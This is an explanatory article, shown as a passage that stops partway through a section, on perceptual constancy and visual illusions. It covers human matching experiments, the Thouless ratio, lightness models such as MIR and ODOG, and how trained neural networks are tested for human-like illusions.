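# Testing AI world models with perceptual constancy and visual illusions

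## Perceptual constancy and how it is measured

Perceptual constancy is the ability to see an object's size, shape, shade or colour as stable while its image changes with distance, angle or light. A bus driving away does not seem to shrink, although its image on the retina at the back of the eye roughly halves in width each time the distance doubles. Psychologists have measured constancy in the laboratory since the 1880s. They have also collected visual illusions, figures whose appearance reliably differs from their measured properties, and many of them regard these illusions as a by-product of constancy.

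Researchers now run both kinds of test on artificial neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples by adjusting large numbers of numerical weights. They are interested partly because of embodied agents, AI systems that act through a body such as a robot or a self-driving car. Many of these agents rely on a world model, which represents or predicts how a scene is laid out and how it will change, and which gets much of its information from cameras. Distance, slant and lighting all affect a camera image, but as with a retinal image, none of them can be determined directly from the image.

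### One image, many scenes

Size constancy means seeing an object's size as stable at different distances. Cohen's *Perceptual Constancy* gives the example of two telephone poles, one a metre away and the other a hundred metres away. They look the same size in an ordinary sense, although the near pole takes up a far larger visual angle (the angle between the lines from the eye to an object's two ends). Visual angle depends on both size and distance, so a plate 20 centimetres wide at 2 metres and a tray 40 centimetres wide at 4 metres cast images of the same width, and an observer who has only the image cannot tell which is which. CUNY's online textbook *Size/Distance Relationships* gives the example of the sun and the moon, which cast images of similar size although the sun is about 400 times wider.

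Shape constancy means seeing an object's shape as stable from different angles. A penny on a table looks round to someone in a chair, even though its image on their retina is an ellipse. When a circle is tilted 45 degrees away from face-on, the short axis of its image is about 0.71 times as long as the long axis. An oval with those proportions, seen face-on, casts the same image. Hatfield (2014) points out in *Psychological Experiments and Phenomenal Experience in Size and Shape Constancy* that any number of other ovals at other slants do too.

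Lightness constancy needs a little vocabulary. Luminance is the light that reaches the eye from a surface, illuminance is the light that falls on the surface, and reflectance is the share of that light it reflects. Lightness is how light or dark the surface itself looks, that is, its perceived reflectance. Lightness constancy means that lightness stays stable while the illuminance changes: a white T-shirt looks white in bright light and in dim light. For a matte surface Patel (2024), in *Realism and Features Supporting Lightness Constancy in Virtual Scenes*, writes the physics as

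L = R × I / π

where L is luminance, R reflectance and I illuminance. Everyday black surfaces have a reflectance near 0.03 and white ones near 0.9. White paper (0.90) in a shadow of 100 lux therefore has the same luminance as a grey card (0.30) in light of 300 lux, about 29 candelas per square metre in both cases. Black paper would match them under 3,000 lux. Vision scientists call the task of working back from the image to the scene an inverse problem, and without further information it has no single solution.

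Perceptual constancy relies on cues, which are features of an image that carry information about the scene, such as a cast shadow or converging lines. Many experiments on constancy remove cues and record the effect on perception.

### Matching experiments

The standard way to measure perceptual constancy is a matching task. An observer looks at a reference object under one set of conditions and adjusts a second object, under different conditions, until the two look the same. The experimenter then compares the observer's setting with the value that would make the real objects equal and the value that would make only their images equal.

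Holway and Boring (1941), in *Determinants of Apparent Visual Size with Distance Variant*, measured size constancy by seating each observer where two long, dark corridors met. Ten feet down one corridor, a projector cast a circle of light whose diameter the experimenter could vary. Down the other, they placed a reference circle at distances from 10 to 120 feet, enlarging it with distance so that it always took up one degree of visual angle. It was about 2 inches across at 10 feet and about 25 inches at 120. The experimenter changed the size of the adjustable circle until the observer reported that the two looked equal. An observer judging by visual angle alone would choose about 2 inches every time. An observer with perfect constancy would match the reference circle's actual size, so the settings would increase linearly with distance.

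They repeated the measurements with fewer and fewer distance cues. The table gives the slope of the settings against distance, where 1 means perfect size constancy and 0 means a match to the size of the retinal image.

| Viewing condition | Slope as measured | Slope after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Both eyes | 1.09 | 0.93 |
| One eye | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| One eye through a 1.8 mm hole | 0.44 | 0.30 |
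| One eye, the hole, and a black cloth tunnel | 0.22 | 0.08 |

The tunnel hid the faint reflections from the corridor's floor and walls. When the reference circle was 100 feet away, its real diameter was about 21 inches. The two people tested in this condition chose 6.0 and 6.8 inches, still well above 2 inches. Holway and Boring noticed a light haze inside the tunnel that may have provided a cue to distance.

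A slope of 1.09 would mean that distant circles looked bigger than they were. Holway and Boring suspected a fault in the set-up, because the same excess appeared when both circles were 10 feet away. The corrected column shows the slopes with that error removed. The sample was only five people, including both experimenters, and their settings varied widely. At 120 feet, with both eyes open, Boring's average was 20.6 inches and a colleague's was 28.4. But the slope dropped at every step, across some 1,500 measurements, so there is little reason to doubt the order. Holway and Boring concluded, in what they called "hardly more than a restatement of the obvious", that people can see size as constant only while they have information besides the image.

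Robert Thouless, a British psychologist, had tested shape ten years earlier, in 1931. Elner and Wright (2014), in *Phenomenal Regression to the Real Object in Physical and Virtual Worlds*, describe the procedure. People looked at circular discs slanted away from them and either drew the shape that each disc presented from where they sat or chose it from ellipses that the experimenter held up. The correct answer was the ellipse in the image, but people consistently gave something rounder, between that ellipse and a circle. Nelson (1953), in *The Perception of a Form in a Dark Field*, reprints one observer's results. When the short axis of the disc's image was 0.56 times the long one, the ratio in the observer's drawings averaged 0.78.

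Thouless called this "phenomenal regression to the real object". *A Study of the Effect of Optical Magnification* (Miller, 1950) quotes his law that what a person sees is "a compromise" between the character of the stimulus and the character that the surrounding cues indicate. Observers could not correct the error even after he told them about it, and it shrank towards zero only as he removed the cues to depth.

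### The Thouless ratio

Thouless also devised a score, which later researchers named the Thouless ratio, for where an observer's perception falls between the image and the real object. For shape, it is (log P − log S) / (log R − log S), where R is the axis ratio of the real object, S is that of its image and P is that of the observer's drawing. For the disc above, R is 1.00, S is 0.56 and P is 0.78, which gives 0.57.

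Lightness researchers use the same formula with other letters. Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy*, define it for an observer who adjusts a match patch in one light until it looks the same as a reference patch in another:

τ = (log rₘ − log r₀) / (log r₁ − log r₀)

- τ (tau) is the Thouless ratio.
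- r₁ is the reflectance of the reference patch.
- rₘ is the reflectance that the observer chooses for the match patch.
- r₀ is the reflectance at which the match patch would have the same luminance as the reference patch. It equals r₁ × i₁ / iₘ, where i₁ is the illuminance at the reference patch and iₘ the illuminance at the match patch.

An observer with no constancy matches luminance, choosing r₀ and scoring 0, while one who matches the real surface chooses r₁ and scores 1.

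Suppose the reference patch has a reflectance of 0.40 and the match patch is under four times as much light. A match patch with a reflectance of 0.10 would then have the same luminance as the reference, so r₀ is 0.10. Full constancy would mean picking 0.40, which is four times r₀. An observer who picks 0.20, which is twice r₀, scores log 2 / log 4 = 0.5.

Equal steps in reflectance do not look equal (the step from 0.05 to 0.10 looks larger than the step from 0.80 to 0.85), and a logarithmic scale roughly allows for that. The logarithms also make the score the same whichever patch the observer adjusts, a property that Elner and Wright stress. If the example is reversed, so that the reference is a 0.20 patch in the strong light and the observer sets the patch in the weak light to 0.40, the same two patches look alike and τ is again 0.5. A score based on plain differences, (rₘ − r₀) / (r₁ −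 r₀), would be one third in the original arrangement and two thirds in the reversed one.

Researchers usually take settings at several light levels, plot log rₘ against log iₘ and fit a straight line, whose slope is τ − 1. A flat line means perfect constancy and a slope of −1 means luminance matching.

Human scores usually fall between 0 and 1. Flachot and colleagues showed people computer-rendered rooms with 14 matte objects, a reference patch in the shade of a large sphere, and a match patch exposed to a lamp of varying strength. Observers adjusted the match patch with a mouse wheel. With every cue in place, the average Thouless ratio was 0.32. An observer with that ratio would choose a reflectance of about 0.16 in the worked example, much closer to the luminance match (0.10) than to the true surface reflectance (0.40). The average covers seven people because Flachot and colleagues excluded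 one observer who did badly throughout and another, the first author, who did unusually well.

A score of 0.32 is low, and the use of pictures probably explains part of it. People show stronger constancy in rich scenes than in bare ones, and when they see only two patches, they tend to match luminance. Patel ran the same kind of shadow-boundary task with real painted surfaces, in a virtual-reality headset and on a flat monitor. Constancy was good in all three, but significantly better with the real surfaces than on the monitor. When the surfaces differed in orientation to the light instead, people did much worse in the headset than with physical objects, and more realistic rendering did not notably help. Most tests of neural networks use rendered images, which put the human volunteers at a disadvantage too, so human scores on these tests are a poor guide to how well people do in a real room.

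The ratio can also overstate constancy. Patel simulated an observer whose settings depended only on the luminance of the reference patch, with no estimate of the lighting or the patch's orientation, and it scored 0.43. Such a rule scores above zero whenever its settings rise less steeply than the luminance, because this affects the ratio in the same way as a partial correction for the lighting. An intermediate score is therefore weak evidence that a system has estimated the lighting. The evidence is stronger if the score falls when the cues to lighting are removed.

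### Instructions change the answer

A match also depends on how the observer understands the question. Hatfield distinguishes "apparent" instructions, which ask people to report how a shape looks regardless of what they believe about it, from "objective" instructions, which ask them to report the shape they think the thing has. Cohen describes a 1986 experiment in which Arend and Reeves had people adjust coloured patches under different lights. When told to match hue and saturation, people made settings that implied the two patches looked quite different. When told to make one patch look as if it were "cut from the same piece of paper" as the other, the same people treated the patches as nearly alike from the start.

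Background knowledge can also affect judgments of shape. In *Judgments of apparent shape contaminated by knowledge of reality*, Taylor and Mitchell put a slanted luminous disc in a dark chamber with no perspective cues and had people reproduce its outline on a screen. People who knew the disc was circular, including trained artists, made the outline too round, while people who believed it was an ellipse did not. According to Nelson's summary, Thouless had found that knowledge of the objects did not seem to add to the effect. The two findings may be consistent if knowledge matters most when cues are scarce.

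People seem to retain information about the image as well as the object. Jorge Morales, Alex Bax and Chaz Firestone ran nine experiments with pictures of tilted coins and coin-like ellipses, asking people to choose between two of them as fast as they could. According to Nautilus' *This Vision Experiment Resolved a Centuries-Old Philosophical Debate*, they concluded that people see a tilted coin as both round "out there" and elliptical "from here". Cohen makes a similar point about a coffee cup that looks uniform in colour although one side is in shade. An observer who saw no difference between the two sides could not see the edge of the shadow. On this view, constancy means that things look similar in some respects and different in others, and Cohen thinks that no one has yet produced a general account of which respects count.

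Researchers disagree about how to test shape constancy fairly, and the disagreement matters for testing machines. Zygmunt Pizlo, who is interested in machine vision, objects to the ellipses used in most experiments. Infinitely many real ellipses could produce the same elliptical image, so he thinks these experiments measure ambiguity. He prefers rectangles because, if the observer knows that the figure is a rectangle, only one shape of rectangle could have produced a given image. Hatfield replies that observers could use that knowledge to work out the shape without the figure ever looking that way. He favors ellipses because they have no standard proportions, so people must rely on what they see. Pizlo's test is more useful to an engineer who wants a robot to grip a box, because assuming that the figure is a rectangle helps with that task. Hatfield's argument is stronger if the question is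 whether a network sees as people do, since a network that has learned that most four-sided things are rectangles could pass Pizlo's test and fail on an unfamiliar shape.

### Illusion figures

In a constancy experiment, the images differ but the observer sees the objects as alike. In most illusion figures, two parts are equal on the page but the observer sees them as different. *Distortion of Visual Space as Inappropriate Constancy Scaling* (Gregory, 1963) attributes this error to constancy operating where it does not belong. The inducer is the part of the figure that causes the error. A matched control is the same figure without the inducer, so any effect that remains cannot be the illusion. Four illusion figures recur in the work on AI.

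- The Ponzo figure has two equal horizontal bars, one above the other, between two lines that converge towards the top like railway tracks. The upper bar looks longer.
- The Müller-Lyer figure has two equal lines, one with fins that fold back along it like arrowheads and one with fins that spread outwards, and the line with arrowheads looks shorter. Dewar, in *Stimulus Determinants of the M-L Illusion and Its Decrement*, tested 456 people and found that longer fins strengthen the effect while a wider angle between the fins weakens it.
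- The Ebbinghaus figure has two equal discs, one in a ring of large discs and one in a ring of small discs, and the disc among large neighbours looks smaller. In an animated version with a single ring that grows and shrinks, the effect is very weak while the central disc stays still and very powerful once the whole figure moves, according to Illusions Index's *Ebbinghaus Illusion*.
- The checker-shadow figure, by the vision scientist Edward Adelson, shows a cylinder casting a shadow across a checkerboard. A light square inside the shadow and a dark square outside it are the same grey on the page, yet the one in the shadow looks far lighter.

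Two simpler lightness figures are related to the last of these. In simultaneous contrast, a grey square on a dark background looks lighter than an identical square on a white one. In Adelson's snake figure, four identical grey diamonds look like two light ones and two dark ones because the patterns around them differ.

Researchers can measure illusions the same way they measure constancy, by matching. An observer shortens one Müller-Lyer line until the two lines look equal, and the amount taken off is the size of the illusion. Repeating this with many figures gives an illusion profile, a record of which illusions a system shows, in which direction, and how strongly.

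### The systems under test

No one can hand a mouse wheel to a neural network, and the substitute depends on what the network puts out.

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "cup" or "dog". It has no output for size or lightness, so researchers compare the activity of its internal units for different pictures, or train a small program to estimate size or shade from that activity.

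A reflectance-estimating network estimates the surface reflectance at each point in a picture, and often the illuminance too. Testing such a network comes closest to the human experiment, because the researcher can look for the match-patch reflectance at which the network's estimates for the two patches agree, and calculate a Thouless ratio from it.

A depth estimator takes a picture, often a single photograph, and outputs the distance from the camera to each visible point. A researcher can test it by drawing converging lines or a shadow on a flat page and checking whether the estimated distances still describe a flat surface.

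A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Researchers can ask it which of two lines is longer, as they would ask a person, but the question is ambiguous for both because "longer" may refer to the lines on the page or the objects in the scene. A VLM's training data may also have included descriptions of the well-known illusion figures.

A video world model generates the next frames of a video from the frames so far, and sometimes also from an action such as turning left. It doesn't answer questions, so researchers measure the objects in the frames it generates, for example to check whether a parked car keeps its proportions as the viewpoint moves around it.

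## Why a system that interprets scenes might see illusions

Gregory's idea that illusions come from constancy operating where it does not belong can be generalized by treating vision as inference. Many different scenes can produce the same image, so a visual system will be right most often if it picks the most probable scene, given the image and what it has learned about how scenes usually look. But a drawing can contain cues to a scene that is not there, such as a painted shadow or converging lines, and a system that relies on those cues will misjudge the drawing.

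### The argument in numbers

Suppose a patch has a luminance of 20, in units where luminance is reflectance times illuminance. If the illuminance is 100, the patch has a reflectance of 0.2, which is a dark grey. If the patch is in shadow and the illuminance is 40, its reflectance is 0.5, a much lighter grey. A system has to choose between the two using the rest of the image and how common each case is.

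Suppose two of these patches are printed on a page with a shadow drawn across one of them, as in the checker-shadow figure. A system that treats the shadow as real, with an illuminance of 40 inside it and 100 outside, will estimate a reflectance of 0.5 for the shaded patch and 0.2 for the other, even though the ink is the same. Both estimates would be correct if the image were a photograph of a real checkerboard.

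Illusions can also be partial. If the system gave the shadow a 50% chance of being real and averaged its two answers, it would put the shaded patch at 0.35, and the illusion would be weaker but in the same direction.

The Ponzo figure works the same way, with distance in place of illuminance. Converging lines in an image usually come from parallel edges that recede from the viewer, and the upper of the figure's two equal bars sits where the lines are closer together, which in a real scene would be farther away. A system that relies on the lines will therefore judge the upper bar to be more distant, and so longer. *Size and Shape Constancies Do Not Affect Perceived Angular Size*, an abstract by Paul Linton, reports that on the traditional account a "far" object seems to take up about 20% more of the visual field than a "near" one with the same image size, but it rejects that account.

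### A model that estimates the lighting

The argument is hard to test until someone specifies the probabilities that determine "the most probable scene". *A model of lightness perception guided by probabilistic assumptions about lighting* (Murray, 2020) specifies them for pictures on a grid of 16 by 16 squares. The model, called MIR (for Markov illuminance and reflectance), contains no trained network. It takes the luminance of each square and outputs a map of reflectance and a map of illuminance whose product is the input.

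Countless pairs of maps would do that, so Murray attached costs to unlikely arrangements within each small block of 2 by 2 squares. The costs express a few assumptions:

- Reflectance mostly lies between 0.03 and 0.90.
- Dim light is more probable than bright light.
- Edges in the lighting are rarer than edges between surfaces, and straighter.
- Both kinds of edge usually fall where the luminance changes.
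- An X-junction, where two edges cross, is evidence that one of them is an edge in the lighting.

The probability of an interpretation is proportional to exp(−total penalty), so each extra unit of penalty divides its probability by about 2.7. The program looks for an interpretation with a low penalty by passing information between overlapping blocks until their estimates are consistent. This usually works well but does not guarantee the best interpretation.

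One figure Murray used was Adelson's argyle pattern, in which light and dark vertical strips cross a field of diamonds. Two of the diamonds have the same luminance, but the one in the dark strip looks lighter. MIR's illuminance map for this figure has bright and dim strips, so MIR assigns the two diamonds very different reflectances. In a control version that removes the impression of strips of light, MIR finds uniform lighting and gives the diamonds the same reflectance.

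MIR also reproduces the snake figure and simultaneous contrast. In simultaneous contrast, it treats the long straight border between the black and white backgrounds as partly a change in lighting, much like the compromise of 0.35 above. It assigns a near-white reflectance to the brightest patch in each region of light, which earlier theorists had to add as a separate rule.

Discounting the lighting does not explain assimilation, where a patch shifts towards the shade of its neighbours. The best-known example is White's illusion, in which grey bars replace parts of the stripes in a black-and-white grating. The bars on the black stripes look lighter, even though most of their border is with white. A model that discounts lighting tends to estimate these bars as darker, because their bright neighbours raise its estimate of the illuminance and so lower its estimate of their reflectance.

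Murray chose the assumptions by hand, partly from earlier research on lightness, and calls them tentative. MIR's successes therefore show that a few plausible assumptions are enough to produce these illusions, but they are weaker evidence that human vision works this way.

### Filters and local contrast

A rival account involves no estimate of the lighting. Allred and Brainard (2009) use the term "local contrast coding" for the idea that lightness depends on something like the ratio between a patch's luminance and that of its surroundings. If a patch has a luminance of 20 and its surroundings 40, halving the light reduces these to 10 and 20 but leaves the ratio at 0.5. The patch therefore looks the same, which gives the system some lightness constancy. The same rule produces simultaneous contrast. A patch of 20 has a ratio of 2 on a background of 10 and 0.5 on a background of 40, so it looks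 lighter on the darker background.

Several computer models develop this idea. The simplest, a high-pass filter, subtracts a blurred copy of the image from the image itself. Retinex, which Edwin Land and John McCann introduced in 1971, compares the luminance of neighbouring points and carries the ratios across the image. ODOG (oriented difference of Gaussians) applies 42 filters, at six orientations and seven scales, and then evens out response strength across orientations. FLODOG, a later version, evens out responses locally and separately for each scale.

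Murray tested MIR against three of these models, using figures printed on paper. Twenty people judged which of two patches in a figure had the lighter ink. To compare each illusion with its control, they also judged which of two figures had the bigger difference between its patches. In the first version of the argyle figure, most people saw a strong illusion but disagreed about its direction, so Murray redrew the figure and tested 17 people on the new version.

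In a broader comparison, *Empirical evaluation of computational models of lightness perception*, Nedimović, Zdravković and Domijan (2022) tested eight models at their default settings on 13 pictures and had 85 people match the patches in the same pictures online. The table combines the two studies and shows how often each model agreed with people.

| Model | Direction of effect, 11 figures (Murray) | Which illusion is stronger, 7 pairs (Murray) | Direction of effect, 8 illusions (Nedimović and colleagues) |
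|---|---|---|---|
| MIR | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| ODOG | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| High-pass filter | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Retinex | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| FLODOG | not tested | not tested | 7 |

MIR looks best or worst depending on the column. The illusions in the last column are mostly varieties of contrast and assimilation. They include none of the argyle or snake patterns that suggest shadows or strips of light, so MIR can make little use of its assumptions about lighting. ODOG got the direction of the illusion right for every one of Murray's figures, but it predicted a stronger illusion in the argyle control than in the argyle figure itself. Retinex and the high-pass filter also failed that comparison. FLODOG did well on direction but was among the models that most exaggerated the size of simultaneous contrast.

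Nedimović and colleagues also included two collages of grey rectangles, which they consider closer to ordinary scenes. People judged the patches in them fairly accurately. MIR was the only model to match people's settings on the collage with 4 surfaces, and no model matched them on the one with 34. Neither account has a model that reproduces everything people see.

An experiment by Rutherford and Brainard is also direct evidence against a simple version of the inference account, in which people work out lightness from the illumination they perceive. Observers adjusted the light in one chamber until it looked the same as the light in another, then adjusted a patch in one to match the lightness of a patch in the other. If the simple version were right, the two patches would then have had equal luminance, but they did not. Changing a patch's immediate surround also changed its lightness without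 changing the perceived illumination. Vision might still use an estimate of the lighting that people cannot report, but that version is harder to test. Murray leaves open whether MIR can accommodate these results.

### Linton's dissent

All of these models try to explain why equal patches look different, but *Five Illusions Challenge Our Understanding of Visual Experience* (Linton, 2025) argues that the patches look the same, because constancy affects only people's judgments about appearance and not appearance itself. Linton's abstract *Lightness and Color Constancies Do Not Affect Perceptual Appearance* gives the example of a grey patch that is 0.5 of the way to black. On the usual view, people experience it as 0.7 or 0.3, depending on whether they take it for a black surface or a white one. Linton thinks they experience 0.5 both times but cannot tell that the two experiences are the same.

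Matching experiments cannot separate these accounts because both predict the same settings, so Linton relies on demonstrations. In one, the surroundings of a disc change slowly until viewers interpret the disc as a different shade, but Linton reports that the disc itself never seems to change. In another, two cars in a perspective drawing appear distorted in size, while rectangles in the same places do not. If that part of the visual field were distorted, the rectangles should look distorted too.

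These demonstrations depend on viewers' reports of their own experience, and people can easily miss a slow change. *Colour Constancy Illumination and Matching* (2015) takes a middle position, in which appearance and judgement both contribute to people's matches, to varying degrees. The dispute has limited importance for research on machines because researchers compare a network's output with a person's answer or setting, which is a judgement on either account. If Linton is right, a network that makes the same error as people resembles human judgement, and the comparison gives no information about human visual experience.

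### What a shared illusion is worth

Suppose a network makes the same error as people on an illusion figure. How much does that support the claim that it interprets scenes, for example by estimating the lighting? The answer depends on how likely the error would be if the claim were false. Bayes' rule expresses this in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the error if the network interprets scenes) / (probability of the error if it does something else)

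Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a network that interprets scenes would show the illusion with probability 0.8, and a network that does something else would show it with probability 0.6. Observing the illusion then multiplies the odds that the network interprets scenes by 0.8 / 0.6, or about 1.3, so a researcher who started at 50% should move to about 57%. If the second probability were 0.2, the odds would quadruple, and the researcher should move to 80%.

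The absence of an illusion is also evidence. With the same invented numbers, if a network does not show the illusion, the researcher should lower their estimate from 50% to 33% in the first case and to 20% in the second.

Simultaneous contrast is close to the first case. Seven of the eight models that Nedimović and colleagues tested got its direction right, whether or not they represented lighting. The comparison between the argyle figure and its control is closer to the second, because MIR passed it and the three models without lighting estimates failed. However, a large trained network may have mechanisms that these models lack, such as recall of the textbook answer.

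Even a model designed to explain an illusion can reproduce it for the wrong reason. In *What image features guide lightness perception?*, Kim, Gold and Murray added random variation to the shade of every part of the argyle figure except the two test diamonds, and had each observer judge the result 10,200 times. They found that people's answers were influenced by the immediate borders of the test diamonds and by the diamonds directly above and below, in the same strip. Two models reproduced the illusion when the researchers marked the lighting boundaries for them by hand, but they used different parts of the figure than people did. One relied on the whole length of the strip and the other on the X-junctions.

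*Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a blog post, sets a stricter standard for evidence than Bayes' rule. It holds that data agreeing with a claim are evidence for it only if the method could have shown the claim to be false. By that standard, the 0.8 against 0.6 result would probably not be evidence at all, whereas Bayes' rule treats it as weak evidence. Both approaches favor the same experiments, such as adding controls and changing the figure in ways that affect one mechanism but not another. For example, Kim and colleagues varied the figure's size and found that people's argyle illusion was about equally strong when the figure was up to four times larger, while ODOG's illusion reversed direction when the figure was five times larger.

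### Counting illusions

Researchers often score a model by the number of illusions it reproduces, which treats every illusion as a separate test. Kobayashi and Shapiro (2025) dispute this approach in *Relationships among lightness illusions uncovered by analyses of individual differences*. If a model predicts five illusions and four of them come from the same mechanism, it has accounted for only two mechanisms. They argue that a model that predicts three unrelated illusions is better, despite its lower score, because it has accounted for three.

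Counting illusions that always occur together as independent evidence can greatly overstate the odds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each illusion multiplies the odds by four. Five independent illusions would multiply them by 4⁵, or 1,024. If four of the five always occur together, those four count as one, and the correct factor is 4², or 16. That is less than the factor of 64 from three independent illusions.

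Kobayashi and Shapiro grouped illusions by measuring how strongly individual people experience them. If two illusions share a mechanism, people who see one strongly should tend to see the other strongly. In their first experiment, 219 people adjusted a patch to match targets in 27 figures. One figure, a control, had no significant effect. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, sorted the other 26 into three groups: contrast, assimilation and White's effect. A second experiment, with 118 people and 14 illusions, produced contrast and assimilation but no separate group for White's effect.

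The groups explained only about a quarter of the variation between people (27.8% in the first experiment and 26% in the second). Some of the rest is noise from uncontrolled home screens, and some is probably specific to individual illusions. In the invented example, the right factor would then be between 16 and 1,024.

Correcting for the overlap did not change the ranking of the three models that Kobayashi and Shapiro tested, but it did show where each one was weak. FLODOG still came first, accounting for 24 of the 26 illusions. On a scale where 1 means a model accounts for a whole group of illusions, ODOG scored 0.85 for contrast and 0.12 for assimilation in the second experiment. FLODOG's assimilation score dropped from 0.97 in the first experiment to 0.55 in the second, which suggests its designers had fitted it too closely to the original figures. None of the models could predict which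 illusions people find strongest.

Kobayashi and Shapiro note that earlier studies of illusions of size, length and angle found only weak correlations between different illusions, but strong ones between versions of the same illusion. Testing ten variants of the Müller-Lyer figure therefore gives little more evidence than testing one, while the Ponzo and Müller-Lyer figures may give almost independent evidence. These correlations were all measured in people. Illusions that are correlated in human vision might have unrelated causes in a network, and the only way to find out is to measure many networks in the same way.

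### Comparing people and machines by their behaviour

The problem is wider than illusions. *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) objects to the common practice of calling a network a good model of human vision because it predicts human responses well. Bowers and colleagues borrow Guest and Martin's example of a digital clock, which perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock but works in an entirely different way. They prefer controlled experiments, which change one feature of an image at a time to find out what a network relies on. Brain-Score, a benchmark that rates networks by their similarity to the brain, includes one such experiment, which compared photographs with line drawings, among other conditions. But the benchmark averages over the conditions, which hides the differences between them. Bowers and colleagues concluded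 that the networks of the time accounted for almost no findings from psychology.

Other researchers replied in the same journal. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) defend deep networks as a general framework for modelling the mind, flexible enough to cover both the broad picture and individual phenomena. *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) accepts much of the criticism. It reports that networks' strategies diverge further from people's as the networks become larger and more accurate, and proposes to correct this through training. Neither reply undermines the case for controlled experiments, such as those that pair an illusion with a matched control.

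Differences in behaviour can also mislead. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics between what a system knows and what it shows in a given test. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests they expect it to fall. Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons with machines fairer.

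- Give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a photograph can make a network label a cat as a dog, though people see no difference. When researchers passed the images through a model of the retina first, the changes needed to fool the networks looked dog-like to people too.
- Give people the machine's limits. Some networks label patterns of noise as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. Zhou and Firestone asked people to choose from the network's own list of labels, and they agreed with it more often than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* re-analysed those results with different statistics, and agreement was still above chance, according to the paper's reviewers.
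- Fit the task to each system. People recognise small crops of a photograph well down to a certain size and then fail abruptly, whereas networks seemed to decline gradually. The networks also failed abruptly once researchers used crops chosen for networks.

Some differences remain after these adjustments. Firestone cites nine image-classifying networks that stayed near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Firestone also suggests that a network may fail to show an illusion because it has "misunderstood" which property to report, as people sometimes do. A missing illusion is therefore weak evidence until researchers show that the network can report the property correctly in a plain figure.

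Human performance needs as much scrutiny as machine performance. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. On Flachot and colleagues' rendered rooms, human volunteers averaged a Thouless ratio of 0.32, where 1 is perfect. A network that scored 1 would judge the surfaces better than the volunteers did, but a network that scored 0.3 would resemble them more.

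## Lightness illusions in trained networks

Murray wrote MIR's assumptions about lighting by hand. A trained network learns regularities from examples instead, so researchers can train it on a task that involves no illusions, such as estimating reflectance, and then test it on illusion figures that were not in its training data. If it makes the same errors as people, those errors come from the task, the training images or the network's design, and researchers can change each of these separately.

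### Artificial leaves under uneven light

In an early experiment of this kind, Corney and Lotto (2007, *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?*) trained 50 very small networks to estimate surface reflectance. They generated the scenes with a "dead leaves" method, which piles up overlapping grey discs, a few large and many small, to imitate some of the statistics of natural photographs. Each disc had a random reflectance between 0 and 1. They multiplied this reflectance map by a lighting map, made from larger, heavily blurred discs, to produce the luminance image. Each network received a 20-by-20-pixel patch of this image and estimated the reflectance at its centre. It had only four units between its 400 inputs and its single output.

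On 10,000 new images, the networks' root-mean-square error was 0.171, compared with about 0.29 for always guessing 0.5. The networks had learned a good deal, but about a fifth of their estimates were off by more than 0.2. The error rose to 0.20 when the target lay on a plain background in even light, much as people's constancy weakens in bare scenes.

Corney and Lotto then placed a grey patch with a luminance of 0.5 on plain backgrounds. The networks' average estimate was about 0.86 on black and 0.33 on white. This is simultaneous contrast, and as in people, the dark background causes most of the effect. Corney and Lotto attribute the asymmetry to dark regions being more ambiguous, which leads to larger errors. Since reflectance and illuminance cannot exceed 1, a luminance of 0.7 can come only from a reflectance between 0.7 and 1, whereas a luminance of 0.1 is compatible with any reflectance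 from 0.1 to 1.

Corney and Lotto put opaque strips in front of the discs in a fifth of the training images and lit the two layers independently, as when someone looks out through the branches of a tree. Networks trained on this mixture showed both simultaneous contrast and White's illusion, while networks trained without the strips still showed simultaneous contrast but not White's illusion. Corney and Lotto's explanation is that when two layers are lit separately, only surfaces in the target's own layer carry information about the light falling on it, and White's figure resembles a row of stripes partly hiding some grey bars. They doubt that such tiny networks represent depth explicitly. The comparison is their best evidence that illusions depend on the training scenes, because removing one feature of the scenes removed one illusion, but they cite it as unpublished data.

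Corney and Lotto also tracked simultaneous contrast, White's illusion and the Hermann grid (a grid whose crossings seem to contain faint spots) during training. The illusions tended to grow as the error in estimating reflectance fell, and they conclude that illusions are causally related to solving the constancy problem. The trend alone doesn't establish a causal link, because an untrained network has no consistent response to a patch's surroundings, so context effects of some kind would probably grow whatever the task.

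### Networks trained on rendered scenes

Murray's group at York University in Toronto has repeated the exercise with much larger networks and more realistic pictures. In the first attempt, *An intrinsic image network evaluated as a model of human lightness perception* (2023), Murray, Brainard and colleagues trained a standard deep network on computer-rendered images of simple geometric objects. On images of that type, it estimated reflectance better than three other computational models. Like people, it had partial constancy, since changes in lighting had a moderate effect on its estimates. But it failed a matching task with unfamiliar stimuli and did not reproduce several illusions. The missing illusions are weak evidence about constancy, because a network that cannot handle unfamiliar pictures may also give meaningless estimates for illusion figures.

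The group's main study is *A deep convolutional neural network trained for lightness constancy*, by Patel, Flachot, Murray and colleagues, which appeared as a preprint in 2025 and then in the *Journal of Vision*. Patel and colleagues trained a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every point of an image, to estimate the reflectance at each pixel in greyscale renderings of geometric objects. They supplied the true reflectance during training, and the network learned to remove most of the shading and shadows from new renderings of this type.

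They then tested it on six illusions and a set of control figures. The argyle, snake, simultaneous-contrast and White's figures are familiar from the work on MIR. The other two are:

- The Koffka figure, a grey ring that lies half on a light background and half on a dark one. The ring looks nearly uniform while it is whole, but when its halves slide apart along the border, they look different.
- The checkerboard illusion, which is unrelated to the checker-shadow figure. A grey square takes the place of one square in an ordinary checkerboard, and it looks darker if its neighbours are black than if they are white. This is assimilation.

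Some figures came in two versions, with the dark regions shown either as dark surfaces or as cast shadows. People also matched the patches in the same figures, so the researchers did not have to rely on measurements from older studies that used different pictures.

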